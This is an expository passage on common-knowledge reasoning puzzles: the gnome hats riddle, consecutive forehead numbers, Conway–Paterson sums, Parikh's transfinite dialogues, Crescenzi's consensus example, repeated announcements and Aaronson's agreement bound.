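| 3 to 8 | all gnomes of one further colour at each ring |
| 9 to 12 | nobody |
| 13 | all gnomes in white and all in black |

The last gnomes leave at ring N. Nobody leaves at seven of the rings, including rings 9 to 12. The riddle asks for N.

Santa's remark has the same role as the father's statement. A gnome with a unique colour would see no hat like his own, so he could never rule out the other colours he does not see. Every colour must therefore occur at least twice, and van Ditmarsch's 2025 analysis shows that the remark conveys exactly this. The proof is delicate because the remark is about what the gnomes can work out after hearing it.

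If a gnome sees only one red hat, its wearer must see another, which can only be the first gnome's own. Both leave at the first ring. If a gnome sees two red hats, he expects their wearers to leave at the first ring unless his own hat is red too. When they stay, he knows his hat is red, and all three leave at the second ring. By the same induction as for the children, k gnomes with the same hat colour leave at ring k − 1, as long as the gnomes still in the hall have more than one hat colour.

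The ten gnomes who leave at the first ring are therefore five pairs, and the yellow hats who leave at the second form four groups of three. Groups of 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 leave at rings 3 to 8 respectively, and two groups of 14 leave at ring 13. No one leaves at rings 9 to 12, which rules out groups of 10 to 13. Each gnome in white sees 13 other white hats and knows that his own is the 14th only because no one left at ring 12.

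By then 10 + 12 + 39 + 28 = 89 gnomes have gone, and 37 remain. Each remaining colour must occur at least 15 times, so there are at most two. If only one colour remains, every gnome sees only that colour, and they all leave at the next ring. In an example from van Ditmarsch, two gnomes wear white, two wear black and eight wear rose. The eight in rose leave at the second ring, although a group of eight would normally wait until the seventh. The possibilities for the 37 gnomes are therefore as follows.

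| Remaining groups | Smaller group leaves | Last group leaves | Silent rings after ring 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | – | 14 | 0 |
| 15 and 22 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| 16 and 21 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 17 and 20 | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| 18 and 19 | 17 | 18 | 3 |

Four of the seven silent rings came before ring 13, so three must follow it. The groups have 18 and 19 members, and N = 18.

The official solution, in Mathekalender's *Loesungsheft 2013* (2013), gives the same groups and the same answer. It applies the k − 1 rule to the last group too, ignoring the possible early exit, but this doesn't change the answer when the last two groups differ by only one gnome. Van Ditmarsch says the early exit doesn't matter for another reason, that the last two groups are equal in size and leave together, but this cannot be right because 37 is odd.

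## Consecutive numbers: finitely many rounds, with no upper limit

Ann and Bob each have a positive whole number written on their forehead. Each sees the other's number but not their own, and it is common knowledge that the two numbers are consecutive. A referee asks them in turn, starting with Ann, whether they know their own number. Suppose Ann has 6 and Bob has 5. Ann knows that her number is 4 or 6, and Bob knows that his is 5 or 7. Each says "I don't know" twice, and then Ann says that her number is 6.

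We write a state as a pair, with Ann's number first. Ann sees only the second number, so she cannot tell (6, 5) from (4, 5). Bob sees only the first, so he cannot tell (6, 5) from (6, 7). Every cell contains two states, except Ann's {(2, 1)} and Bob's {(1, 2)}, because anyone who sees a 1 must have a 2. If we link each pair of states that one agent confuses, and label the link A for Ann or B for Bob, the states form two chains:

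- Ann's number is even: (2, 1) –B– (2, 3) –A– (4, 3) –B– (4, 5) –A– (6, 5) –B– (6, 7) –A– …
- Ann's number is odd: (1, 2) –A– (3, 2) –B– (3, 4) –A– (5, 4) –B– (5, 6) –A– …

The two chains are the cells of the meet, so it is common knowledge which agent has the even number. The agents' answers must provide the remaining information needed to identify the numbers.

| Answer | Speaker | Where the speaker would know, if Ann's number is even | Where the speaker would know, if Ann's number is odd |
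|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | (2, 1) | nowhere |
| 2 | Bob | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 3 | Ann | (4, 3) | (3, 2) |
| 4 | Bob | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
| 5 | Ann | (6, 5) | (5, 4) |

Each "I don't know" removes the states in its row, which shortens the chains from the end. Ann's first answer removes (2, 1), so Bob would then know his number in (2, 3). His "I don't know" removes (2, 3), and the removals continue up the chain in the same way. As in the standoff over the card, only the fourth answer gives either of them new information about the numbers. It removes (4, 5), which leaves Ann with (6, 5).

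The logician Rohit Parikh gives the general formula in *Finite and Infinite Dialogues*. If the smaller number is n, someone first knows their own number at answer n when Ann's number is even, and at answer n + 1 when it is odd. The odd case takes one more answer because Bob would know at the end of that chain, and he answers second. The person with the larger number always finds out first, and the other finds out immediately afterwards. In (6, 5), for example, Bob knows that his number is 5 once Ann has named hers, because in (6, 7) she would still have said "I don't know".

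If both people answer at the same time, each round removes one state from each chain, and the person with the larger number knows in round n. In *It's Common Knowledge*, Borodin, Duncan and colleagues (2019) allow 0 as a number and let the two numbers differ by any known amount D. Whoever sees the smaller number m then knows in round ⌊m/D⌋ + 1. (Their final formula mistakenly uses the larger number instead of m.) For example, the numbers 57 and 58 take 58 rounds, but 57 and 67 take six.

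According to van Ditmarsch, the first known version of the puzzle is a card game that J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Each card has consecutive numbers on its two sides (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on), and a referee holds one up between two players so that each sees one side. Either player may veto the round. If neither does, the player who sees the higher number wins. A player who sees a 1 would lose, and therefore vetoes. A player who sees a 2 expects the other player to veto if the other side is a 1. If no veto comes, the other side must be a 3, so the player who sees the 2 vetoes. By induction, someone vetoes every round. Littlewood did not specify when the players must decide, so his version has no definite number of steps.

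### Why the first answers seem useless

*The Conway Paradox*, by van Emde Boas, Groenendijk and Stokhof, contrasts the induction with an argument that the questioning never ends. In our example, Ann and Bob can both predict that the first three answers will be "I don't know". According to the argument, the first round therefore gives them no information, so they begin the second round where they began the first, and the same is true of every later round.

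The mistake is in the claim that they are back where they began, since (6, 5) starts fifth from the end of its chain and moves one place closer with each answer. The mistake is easy to make because the chains look almost the same after each answer. From the second answer on, the only changes are that Ann and Bob swap roles and every number goes up by one. The chains also remain infinitely long, so counting the remaining states shows no progress.

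Van Emde Boas and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the induction, because it seems to require Ann and Bob to have worked out the whole game in advance and each to know that the other has done so. They considered this unreasonable, so they built a model in which each "I don't know" removes the possibilities incompatible with it, without advance planning. They checked on an example that the game still ends.

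Parikh has a similar worry, since Ann's reasoning is sound only if Bob thinks as she believes he does. He therefore describes the agents' behaviour as a rule that an outsider can check. If Ann sees the number b, she says "I don't know" ⌊b/2⌋ times and then names b + 1, unless Bob has already named his number. If Bob sees a, he says it ⌊(a − 1)/2⌋ times and then names a + 1, unless Ann has named hers. Neither ever names a wrong number, whatever they may be thinking about each other. (Parikh's slides have Bob say "I don't know" once too often when he sees an even number.)

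### Why no other rule is faster

Parikh shows that no prearranged code would let Ann and Bob do better. He allows any rule under which each answer depends only on what the speaker sees and on the earlier answers, as long as nobody ever names a wrong number. A speaker may even say "I don't know" when they do know.

His lemma concerns a state s in which Ann is the first to name her number, at answer k. If t is another state that she confuses with s, then in t Bob would have been the first to name his number, and he would have done so before answer k. The same holds with Ann and Bob exchanged. The proof has two steps:

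1. At answer k, Ann names her number in s. She cannot give the same answer in t, where it would be wrong. But she sees the same thing in both states, so the earlier answers must have been different. In s they were all "I don't know", so in t someone had already named a number.
2. Suppose that Ann was the first to do so in t, at some answer m before k. By the same reasoning with s and t exchanged, someone would have named a number in s before answer m. This contradicts the assumption that nobody did so before answer k. It must therefore have been Bob.

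Suppose some rule lets Ann be the first to name her number in (6, 5). By the lemma, Bob would have named his earlier in (4, 5), Ann hers earlier still in (4, 3), Bob his before that in (2, 3), and Ann hers before that in (2, 1). Each of these five answers comes at a different turn, so the one in (6, 5) cannot come before the fifth turn. In general, a chain of m states gives a lower bound of m answers, provided that the links alternate between the agents and the first link belongs to whoever answers first.

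Bob cannot answer first in (6, 5) under any rule. If he did, Ann would have answered earlier in (6, 7), Bob earlier still in (8, 7), and so on up the chain without end, but only finitely many answers can come before any given one. The same two arguments work for every pair of numbers, so the usual strategy is the fastest in every state. In the chain where Ann's number is odd, the bound is one higher because Bob must answer first in (1, 2) and cannot do so before the second answer.

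If the numbers could also be zero or negative, both chains would be endless in both directions, and neither Ann nor Bob would ever find out their own number. With 6 and 5 on their foreheads, Ann and Bob can each tell that both numbers are positive, but Günther and Mustată (2013) point out in *On a game on graphs* that this is not enough. It must be common knowledge that both are positive, which is also why the children's father had to say publicly what they could all see.

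The lemma also shows that nobody ever learns the state if the links form a cycle. Suppose Ann and Bob wear neighbouring hours on a clock face, so that 12 is next to 1. The chains now close into two rings of twelve states. If someone could name a number in one of these states, then by the lemma someone could do so earlier in the next state round the ring, earlier still in the state after that, and so on back to the original state. The answer in the original state would then have to come before itself, which is impossible.

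Günther and Mustată place the two players on neighbouring points of any finite connected network, where each sees only the other's position. They prove that one of them can always work out their own position if and only if the network is a tree, meaning it has no cycles. The fastest strategy is again to remove the end points one after another.

A tree does not guarantee that both players learn their numbers. Suppose it is common knowledge that the numbers go no higher than 8. In (8, 7), Bob would see the 8 and know that he has a 7, so the eliminations start from both ends of the chain. After three answers, only (4, 5) and (6, 5) are left, and Bob says that his number is 5. If the state is (6, 5), this is one answer sooner than without the upper limit. But Ann can already see the 5, so Bob's answer doesn't help her, and she never learns whether she has a 4 or a 6. Günther and Mustată show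 that players who agree on a code in advance can avoid this on any tree. Here, they could agree that Bob stays silent on that turn if he sees a 6, and Ann would then know her number on the next turn.

### Finite for each pair, but not for all pairs

With finite partitions, the number of cells limits the number of informative announcements, whichever state is true. In this puzzle, both agents have infinitely many cells, so this limit doesn't apply. Each pair of numbers needs only finitely many answers, but there is no upper limit across all pairs, because the pair n and n + 1 takes at least n answers.

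Ann and Bob each know a limit before they start. Ann sees a 5, so she knows someone will find out by the fifth answer. Bob sees a 6, so he knows it will happen by the sixth. Yet no limit is common knowledge. Bob thinks Ann may be looking at a 7, in which case she would think it could take seven answers, and the same reasoning extends to every higher number.

Even the average number of answers can be infinite. Suppose the smaller number is n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), a distribution that Parikh uses in a betting version of the puzzle, and that Ann is equally likely to have either number. Ten answers are then enough about nine times in ten. But the average is at least

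$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n \cdot \frac{1}{n(n+1)} = \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 + \dots,$$

which has no finite sum. If each value of n were half as likely as the one before, the average would be only 2.5.

The number of answers needed depends on the length of the chain, not the size of the numbers. If the rule is that one number is double the other, 1,000,000 and 2,000,000 take at most eight answers, because we can halve a million only six times before reaching an odd number. Consecutive numbers of that size take a million answers.

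Parikh considers any function g such that one number is g of the other. In the original puzzle g(n) is n + 1, and in this one it is 2n. He assumes that applying g once or twice never returns the starting number. Whatever the state, someone learns it after finitely many answers if working backwards through g always comes to an end and only finitely many numbers share any given value of g. Without the second condition, there can be a state that no one learns after any finite number of answers.

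### More than two people

A third person can shorten the puzzle. Suppose three people wear consecutive numbers, say 5, 6 and 7, and answer simultaneously. The person with the 6 sees a 5 and a 7 and knows their own number in the first round. The person with the 5 sees a 6 and a 7, so they at first consider 8 possible too. But if they had an 8, the person with the 7 would have been in the middle and would have known in the first round. Borodin and colleagues show that two rounds are enough for everyone, however large the numbers are.

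The number of rounds is unlimited again if people can share a number. Suppose N people know that their numbers, which may include 0, take exactly two values, m and m + 1, but not what m is. If P of them have the larger number, Borodin and colleagues find that these P people know it in round

$$m(N-1) + P.$$

With m = 0, this is the muddy children's rule. With two people, P is 1 and the formula gives m + 1, which matches the result for consecutive numbers starting from 0. The two puzzles are parts of one longer chain. Someone who sees P − 1 larger numbers is unsure whether there are P or P − 1 in all, and someone who sees only copies of m is unsure whether their own number is m + 1 or m − 1.

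Cycles are also less of an obstacle with three agents. The lemma's second step shows that the *other* agent must have answered earlier, but with three agents there are two others, and the one who answered earlier may not be the one whose link comes next in the cycle.

### A list of possible sums

Three people each wear a non-negative whole number, and a referee writes 6, 7 and 8 on a blackboard. She truthfully says that one of these is the sum of their numbers, then asks each person in turn whether they know their own number, until someone does. Suppose all three wear a 2. Each sees two 2s and concludes that their own number could be 2, 3 or 4.

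The puzzle comes from *A Headache-Causing Problem* (Conway, Paterson and Moscow, 1977). Conway and Paterson listed the city of Moscow as the third author to credit its hospitality, as Khovanova (2008) recounts in *A Math Paper by Moscow, U.S.S.R*. Because of this paper, people often name the consecutive numbers puzzle after Conway too, which van Ditmarsch considers a mistake.

Conway and Paterson proved that the questioning must end after finitely many questions if the list has no more sums than there are people. Before giving the proof, they pretend to refute the theorem by arguing that everyone can predict the first round. From the resulting contradiction they derive 0 = 1, and from that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

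The actual proof starts from the fact that only finitely many combinations of numbers fit the list. Suppose that some of these are never eliminated, and call the set of them S. For each combination in S and each person, S must contain another combination that differs only in that person's number. Otherwise the person would eventually know. It remains to show that with N people, any such set contains at least N + 1 different sums:

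1. With one person, the set must contain two different numbers, which are two different sums.
2. With N people, take the combinations in S where Ann's number has its lowest value. Changing someone else's number leaves Ann's as it is, so these combinations form a set of the same kind for the other N − 1 people. By induction, they have at least N different sums.
3. Among these combinations, choose one with the largest sum. S contains another that differs from it only in Ann's number, which must be higher. Its sum is therefore larger than all the others, which makes at least N + 1.

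A list of at most N sums is too short for this, so S must be empty.

If each person has a 2 and the possible sums are 6, 7 and 8, there are 109 combinations at first, and the first yes comes at the nineteenth question. By then four combinations are left: (2, 2, 2), (2, 3, 2), (2, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 3). The first person has a 2 in all of them, so she knows her number. The other two never learn theirs, because their links join these four combinations in a cycle.

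If the referee adds a 9 to the list, the questioning never ends. Each person can then have a 2 or a 3. These eight combinations have sums from 6 to 9, and switching any one person's number between 2 and 3 gives another of the eight. The same construction works for any list of N + 1 consecutive sums, so the theorem's condition cannot be relaxed to allow one more sum.

The theorem does not limit the number of questions in terms of the number of people alone. For two people and two possible sums, the solution to a problem on the *32nd IMO 1991 shortlist*, for the International Mathematical Olympiad, gives an explicit bound. In the forehead version with positive numbers, if Ann has the number a and the two sums differ by d, someone knows by question

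$$2\left\lceil \frac{a}{d} \right\rceil.$$

If both have a 6 and the list is 12 and 13, they need all twelve questions that the bound allows. If the list is 12 and 18, Bob knows his number at the second question, because Ann would have known hers at the first if he had been wearing a 12.

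## Dialogues that no finite number of announcements completes

In the consecutive numbers puzzle, every pair of numbers needs finitely many answers. In *Finite and Infinite Dialogues*, Parikh changes the rule that links the two numbers and finds pairs for which no finite number of answers is enough. These dialogues still have a definite end, but to locate it we have to number answers that follow infinitely many others.

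The *ordinals* continue the count past the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The next ordinal after all of these is ω·2, followed by ω·2 + 1. Suppose answer 1 comes half a minute before noon, answer 2 a quarter of a minute before, answer 3 an eighth, and so on. Then all the answers with finite numbers come before noon, and answer ω comes exactly at noon. No answer comes immediately before answer ω or answer ω·2. The states that remain at such a point are the ones that survived every earlier answer.

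### One number with infinitely many partners

Ann and Bob again wear a number each and see only the other's. This time, their two numbers must be neighbours in one of these lists:

- 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, …
- 1, 2
- 1, 4, 6
- 1, 8, 10, 12, 14
- 1, 16, 18, 20, …, 30
- and so on, with one list for each power of two

Ann has a 1, Bob has a 3, and Ann answers first. She sees the 3, so she knows her number is 1 or 5. Bob sees the 1, so his number could be 3 or any power of two from 2 upwards.

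If Bob had a 2, Ann would know at once that she had a 1, because 2 has no other neighbour. Her first "I don't know" therefore tells him that he does not have a 2. If he had a 4, she would think that she might have a 6. But if she had a 6, Bob would see it, know that he had a 4, and say so at answer 2. When he didn't, she would name her 1 at answer 3. Longer lists take more answers to eliminate, again starting from the far end.

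| Bob's possible number | Chain of states to eliminate | Ann's answer that rules the number out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 4 | (1, 4) –A– (6, 4) | 3 |
| 8 | (1, 8) –A– (10, 8) –B– (10, 12) –A– (14, 12) | 5 |
| 16 | (1, 16) –A– (18, 16) –B– … –A– (30, 28) | 9 |
| 32 | 16 states | 17 |

For each power of two 2ᵏ from 4 onwards, Ann's answer number 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 rules out 2ᵏ. After any finite number of answers, Bob therefore still has infinitely many powers of two to rule out. But each one is ruled out at some finite stage, so after all the finite stages he knows that he has a 3. Ann speaks at stage ω and still doesn't know whether she has a 1 or a 5. Bob names his 3 at stage ω + 1.

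With consecutive numbers, only the last "I don't know" gave anyone new information about the numbers. Here, Bob learns something new about his own number infinitely many times, but Ann learns nothing about hers until he speaks at ω + 1, and she can work out in advance that she will wait that long. If they wore 5 and 3, she would know her number at ω + 2, and with 5 and 7, Bob would know his at ω + 3. If they swapped the original numbers, so that Ann had the 3, she would know her number one stage sooner, at ω, because the first turn after the finite answers is hers.

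A prearranged code would not help them if nobody may ever name a wrong number. By Parikh's chain lemma, if Bob were the first to speak in (1, 3), at the nth answer, Ann would have to speak before the nth answer in every state (1, 2ᵏ). The chains that start from these states have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … states, and a chain of m states takes at least m answers, so no n is large enough for all of them. Ann cannot be the first to speak in (1, 3) either, because the list 1, 3, 5, 7, … would then require earlier and earlier answers without end.

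### Removing isolated points

Parikh compares this process to one that Georg Cantor and Ivar Bendixson studied in the 1880s. A point of a set is *isolated* if some neighbourhood of it contains no other point of the set. In the set made up of 0 and the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, every point except 0 is isolated. Removing all the isolated points leaves only 0, which is then isolated, so a second removal leaves nothing.

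More complicated sets take more removals, possibly infinitely many. At each limit position, such as ω, we keep the points that remain after all the earlier steps. By the Cantor–Bendixson theorem, a closed set, meaning one that contains all its limit points, has no isolated points left after countably many steps. The remainder is either empty or a *perfect* set, a closed set in which every point has other points of the set arbitrarily close to it. Every non-empty perfect set has as many points as the whole line.

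In the dialogue, a state is isolated for Ann if it is the only one left in her cell, and likewise for Bob. Saying "I don't know" removes the states that are isolated for the speaker. The state (1, 3) in Bob's infinite cell is like the point 0, because it becomes isolated only after all the other states in that cell have been removed. The dialogue differs mainly in having two kinds of isolation, one for each speaker. For example, (6, 4) is isolated for Bob but not for Ann, and removing it makes (1, 4) isolated for her.

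If repeated removal eventually leaves no states, someone eventually names their number in every state. If a core of states remains, nobody can ever name a number in any of them. Parikh proved that when Ann and Bob take turns in this order, no safe rule gives an answer at an earlier stage, finite or infinite. So a safe rule that works in every state exists exactly when the core is empty. A core can be small, unlike a perfect set on the line. When Ann and Bob wore neighbouring hours on a clock face, the core consisted of all 24 states.

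Waiting past ω doesn't always help. *Infinite Blue Eyes Puzzle* (2016) considers a version of the muddy children in which infinitely many islanders have blue eyes and try to work out their own eye colour. Nobody can do so on any finite day, on day ω, or on any later day. The finite days rule out every state with finitely many blue-eyed islanders. The two states in an islander's cell differ only in that islander's eye colour, so if one has infinitely many blue-eyed islanders, so does the other, and both remain. The core consists of all states with infinitely many blue-eyed islanders.

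In number games, whether the dialogue always ends depends on the function g that links the two numbers. In Parikh's game, g(n) is n + 2 for odd n, 1 for the powers of two, and n − 2 for all other even numbers. He calls g *well founded* if there is no endless sequence in which each number is g of the next. For example, going backwards from 7, we pass 5, 3 and 1, choose a power of two such as 8, and then pass 10 and 12 before stopping at 14. A larger power of two would give a longer path, but every path stops, so g is well founded. Parikh proved that the dialogue ends in every state, at a finite stage or a later one, exactly when g is well founded.

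The further condition that guaranteed finite dialogues was that only finitely many numbers share any value of g. A player who sees the number a considers g(a) possible, along with every number whose g is a, so the condition means that all cells are finite. By König's lemma, a tree with finitely many branches at each point and no endless path is finite, so only finitely many states have to be eliminated before any given one. Parikh's game violates the condition only because all the powers of two share the value 1.

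Other rules can lead far beyond ω + 1. Parikh remarks that the trees of computable well-founded functions reach every height below the Church–Kleene ordinal, the first ordinal that no program can describe as an ordering of whole numbers.

### Three people who wait through infinity twice

Crescenzi gives an example that goes past ω·2. The state is a positive whole number, and three people have these partitions:

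- Ann: {1, 2, 7}, {3, 4}, {5}, {6, 9}, {8, 11}, {10, 13}, {12, 15}, …
- Bob: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8}, {9, 10}, …
- Carol: {1, 5, 9, …}, {2, 6, 10, …}, {3, 7, 11, …}, {4, 8, 12, …}

At each stage, Ann, Bob and Carol each say either "I know the state, and it is k" or "I do not know the state". Bob exchanges these messages with Ann and with Carol, but Ann and Carol never hear each other, so the messages are not public. Who talks to whom is common knowledge.

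The true state is 4. Ann and Bob both know from the start that it is 3 or 4, so they cannot help each other. Carol can tell 3 from 4, but she cannot yet rule out 8, 12, 16 and so on. If all three revealed their cells, they would know the state immediately.

Instead, everyone says "I do not know" for a very long time. At the outset, only Ann could know the state, and only if it were 5. After hearing her first message, Bob could tell 5 from 6. His next message would let Ann tell 6 from 9, hers would let Bob tell 9 from 10, and so on up the chain 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, …. Carol, who hears Bob, learns to recognise the same states. Nobody considers any of these states possible, but the messages change what each person would know in them.

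| Stage | What has changed by the end of it |
|---|---|
| All finite stages | Everyone would recognise 5, 6, 9, 10, 13, 14, … |
| ω | Carol's first two cells have shrunk to {1} and {2}, apart from the states she already recognises |
| ω + 1 | Bob, who hears Carol, can tell 1 from 2 |
| ω + 2 | Ann, who hears Bob, can tell 1, 2 and 7 apart |
| ω + 3, ω + 4, … | 7, 8, 11, 12, 15, 16, … become recognisable in turn |
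| ω·2 | Carol has ruled out 8, 12, 16, … and knows that the state is 4 |
| ω·2 + 1 | Carol has told Bob |
| ω·2 + 2 | Bob has told Ann |

The dialogue has two infinite waits because the second chain, 7, 8, 11, 12, …, cannot start until Ann can separate 7 from 1 and 2. To do that, she depends on what Bob announces, Bob depends on what Carol announces, and Carol can recognise 1 and 2 only after the whole first chain is finished.

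The dialogue would be infinite even without private channels. If everyone heard every message, the same partitions would still require ω·2 + 1 stages. Only the last step, in which Bob passes Carol's news on to Ann, would be unnecessary.

All three send the same message at every stage before ω·2 + 1, but this is only a partial consensus. For example, Ann would have sent a different message at the first stage in state 5. They reach full consensus, and with it common knowledge of what everyone says, at stage ω·2 + 2.

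### Why such dialogues always reach consensus

Crescenzi proves that this outcome is general, holding for any finite number of agents with partitions of any size over any set of states. As in the finite case, the agents must be like-minded and their messages must have the sure-thing property. They then reach a consensus if two-way channels connect every pair of agents, directly or through others, and if the dialogue may continue through infinite ordinals.

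The proof starts from a stage after which no agent's partition changes. If two agents still sent different messages in some state, then some pair of agents with a direct channel between them would also send different messages in that state. At least one of the pair could learn something from the other, so that agent's partition would change, which contradicts the assumption.

With infinitely many states, the sure-thing property has to hold for unions of infinitely many disjoint events. Suppose that the state is any whole number, and agents announce only whether they have narrowed it down to finitely many possibilities. If "finitely many" is the right announcement for each of two disjoint events, it is also right for their union, but it may be wrong for the union of infinitely many such events. If one agent knows the exact number and the other knows nothing about it, the first will always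 say "finitely many" and the second will always say "infinitely many". Their disagreement is common knowledge from the start, and neither learns anything from the other's announcement.

The theorem also limits the length. If there are n agents and |X| states, the number of stages before the dialogue stops changing is at most

$$n\,|X|.$$

With finitely many states, the bound n|X| holds because each stage before the end splits at least one cell of at least one agent, and no agent can have more than |X| cells. For ten muddy children and the 1,023 states that remain after their father's statement, the bound is 10,230, which is twice what we got by counting cells and over a thousand times the true number of informative rounds. With infinitely many states, n|X| is the same size of infinity as |X|. For Ann, Bob and Carol, the bound therefore shows only that there are countably many stages, which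 would also be true if the dialogue lasted ω stages, ω·2 + 2 stages or far longer.

### Repeating one sentence until nothing changes

Each silent round of the muddy children puzzle has the same effect as announcing "none of you knows whether you are muddy", so a series of silent rounds repeats the same announcement. Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, studies repeated announcements of any sentence about facts and what agents know. With each announcement, everyone deletes from the model the states in which the sentence is false at that moment. The question is how many repetitions it takes before the model stops changing.

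Repeating the announcement always stops deleting states eventually, possibly at an infinite stage, because deleted states never return and there are only so many to delete. The sentence is then true in every remaining state, so if any remain, it is common knowledge there. In a finite model, the number of repetitions is at most the number of states. With a single agent, 2ᵏ repetitions are enough for a sentence that mentions k basic facts, even if there are infinitely many states, because states in the same cell that agree on those facts are kept or deleted together.

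Yamada proves that with more agents, the model stops changing by stage ω if every cell is finite. Whether a sentence is true in a state depends only on the states that Liang's ant can reach from there in some fixed number of jumps. If the cells are finite, there are only finitely many such states, so after enough repetitions, all those that will drop out at a finite stage have done so. A state that survives every finite stage therefore has the same surroundings at ω as it had after those repetitions. The sentence is still true there, so announcing it again removes nothing. This matches the number games, where finite cells kept each pair's dialogue finite and Bob's one infinite cell made the dialogue continue past ω.

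If at least one cell is infinite, there is no general limit. Yamada constructs one sentence that can take any number of repetitions, finite or infinite, in partition models with only two agents. The states are countdowns, which are finite decreasing sequences of ordinals below a chosen bound. Ann cannot tell a countdown of odd length from its one-number continuations, and Bob cannot tell a countdown of even length from its one-number continuations. In this model, the sentence amounts to "this countdown has a one-number continuation that cannot itself be continued", counting only the countdowns that remain.

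With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, there are seven countdowns. The first announcement removes the four that end in 0, the second removes the two that end in 1, and the third removes the last one, 2 alone. If countdowns can start at ω as well as at any finite number, the countdown that consists of ω alone has infinitely many continuations, and one of them drops out at each finite stage. The sentence therefore stays true for that countdown through every finite repetition and becomes false at stage ω. Announcing it again would remove this last state. Yamada's *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) has a similar example for beliefs, which can be false, where a sentence's truth value first changes at stage ω.

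These constructions end with an empty model. According to Yamada, repeatedly announcing a sentence eventually empties every partition model exactly when the sentence can never be common knowledge. "It is raining, and Bob does not know it" meets this condition because Bob cannot know the whole sentence. The condition fails for "None of the children knows whether they are muddy", which is common knowledge before the father speaks.

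Yamada shows that if a sentence settles every model at a finite stage, including infinite models, then a single number of repetitions is enough for all of them. If there were no such number, we could take one model that needs more than one repetition, another that needs more than two, and so on, and combine them as separate parts of one large model. Each announcement would act on every part separately, so the large model would not settle at any finite stage. The consecutive numbers behave like this large model. Each pair drops out at a finite stage, but the model as a whole stops changing only at ω, when no pairs are left.

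All of this depends on everyone hearing the same announcement. *True Lies* (2016) points out that if people repeat an event that is not public, the model may never stop changing.

### The objection that such dialogues are fanciful

Nobody can listen to infinitely many answers, and Crescenzi accepts that infinite dialogues may sound fanciful. He gives three replies. First, he is interested in which dialogues lead to consensus in principle, not in practice. Second, an infinite dialogue can also represent people drawing conclusions from each other's conclusions, and the question is then how long this process must be. For comparison, he cites a 1994 result by Lipman that in some games, players reach common knowledge of their rationality only after eliminating strategies through infinite ordinals. Third, infinite dialogues are necessary only when the messages carry little information.

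The second reply works for only part of his own example. Carol can work out every message up to stage ω + 3 in her head, because all three would say "I do not know" in each state that she considers possible. But at stage ω + 4, Bob would say that the state is 8 if it were, so she learns something from his "I do not know", and from infinitely many of his later messages. She cannot work these out by reasoning alone, just as Bob cannot work out by reasoning alone that Ann will never name her number in Parikh's game. Lipman's players differ because they receive no messages at all. Crescenzi's last reply is more convincing, because a single exchange of cells would have finished the dialogue.

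Infinite dialogues also depend on people refusing to take any risk. Crescenzi describes a version of his example in which people bet instead of speaking. At each stage, each person may bet on a state, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or decline and get 0. They choose the option with the best worst case, so they bet only when they are certain. By watching their neighbours' bets, they learn exactly what they would have learned from the messages, and at the same stages.

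Parikh shows what happens in his number games when the players are willing to accept a small chance of error. The number n again has probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and each player is equally likely to wear n or g(n). A player who names the right number wins one dollar, and one who names a wrong number loses $1,000. Both players maximise their expected winnings, and this is common knowledge. If p is a player's probability of being right, it is worth speaking when

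$$p - 1000\,(1 - p) > 0,$$

that is, when the odds are better than 1,000 to 1.

When Bob sees the 1, he puts the probability that he has a 3 at 68 per cent. Ann's answers 1, 3, 5 and 9 rule out 2, 4, 8 and 16, which raises the odds of a 3 to about 394 to 1. Her answer 17 rules out 32, the odds rise above 1,500 to 1, and he names his 3 at answer 18. If he were unwilling to risk a mistake, he would wait until ω + 1. If a wrong number cost a million dollars, he would speak at answer 514.

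If Bob had a 64, he would still say 3 at answer 18 and lose $1,000. If he had kept waiting, Ann would have named her 1 at answer 33.

Parikh's theorem is that someone always speaks after finitely many answers, for every well-founded g, any stakes, and any probabilities that give each state some weight. To prove it, suppose that in some states nobody ever speaks, and choose such a case as close as possible to the ends of the tree. A player who sees the number x then has either g(x) or one of the numbers whose g is x. If it were one of the latter, somebody would have spoken after finitely many answers. Continued silence therefore rules out more and more of these numbers, and the total probability of the rest shrinks towards zero, even if there are infinitely many. Eventually naming g(x) becomes a good bet, which contradicts the assumption that nobody ever speaks.

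If g and the probabilities are computable, then so is a strategy that keeps the chance of error below any chosen positive level. The players can use this strategy without being able to follow a dialogue through infinite ordinals.

The theorem covers two-player number games, not exchanges like the one between Ann, Bob and Carol, which involve no probabilities. It also requires g to be well founded. Parikh proves that if g is not well founded, there are probabilities and a level of risk for which no strategy works. For example, if all 24 states on the clock face are equally likely, a player who named the same state in two of them would be wrong at least half the time, so players who accept only a one per cent risk can speak only when they are certain. Since they are never certain, they never speak.

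## Agreeing approximately, whatever the size of the partitions

The earlier bounds on Ann and Bob's dialogues grow with their partitions, and if both partitions are infinite there may be no bound at all. This changes if the two only have to come close. Let ε be the largest gap between their probabilities that they are willing to ignore, and δ the chance they accept of missing this target. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their probabilities come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

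$$\frac{1}{\delta \varepsilon^2}$$

announcements. If ε and δ are both 0.1, that is 1,000 announcements, even if the partitions have millions of cells. Aaronson had expected the opposite. He started from the conjecture that honest, rational people might go on disagreeing because the conversation they need would take too long.

### Why large changes run out

Cass, the onlooker with no private information, adopts each speaker's number in turn. Let v₀ be her prior probability and vₜ the number in the t-th announcement. The next announcement divides the states still possible for her into groups and gives the event's probability in the group that contains the true state. This number may be higher or lower than vₜ, but its average over the groups, weighted by their probabilities, is vₜ.

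If a number changes by an amount that averages zero, its square rises on average by the square of the change:

$$E[v_{t+1}^2] = E[v_t^2] + E[(v_{t+1} - v_t)^2].$$

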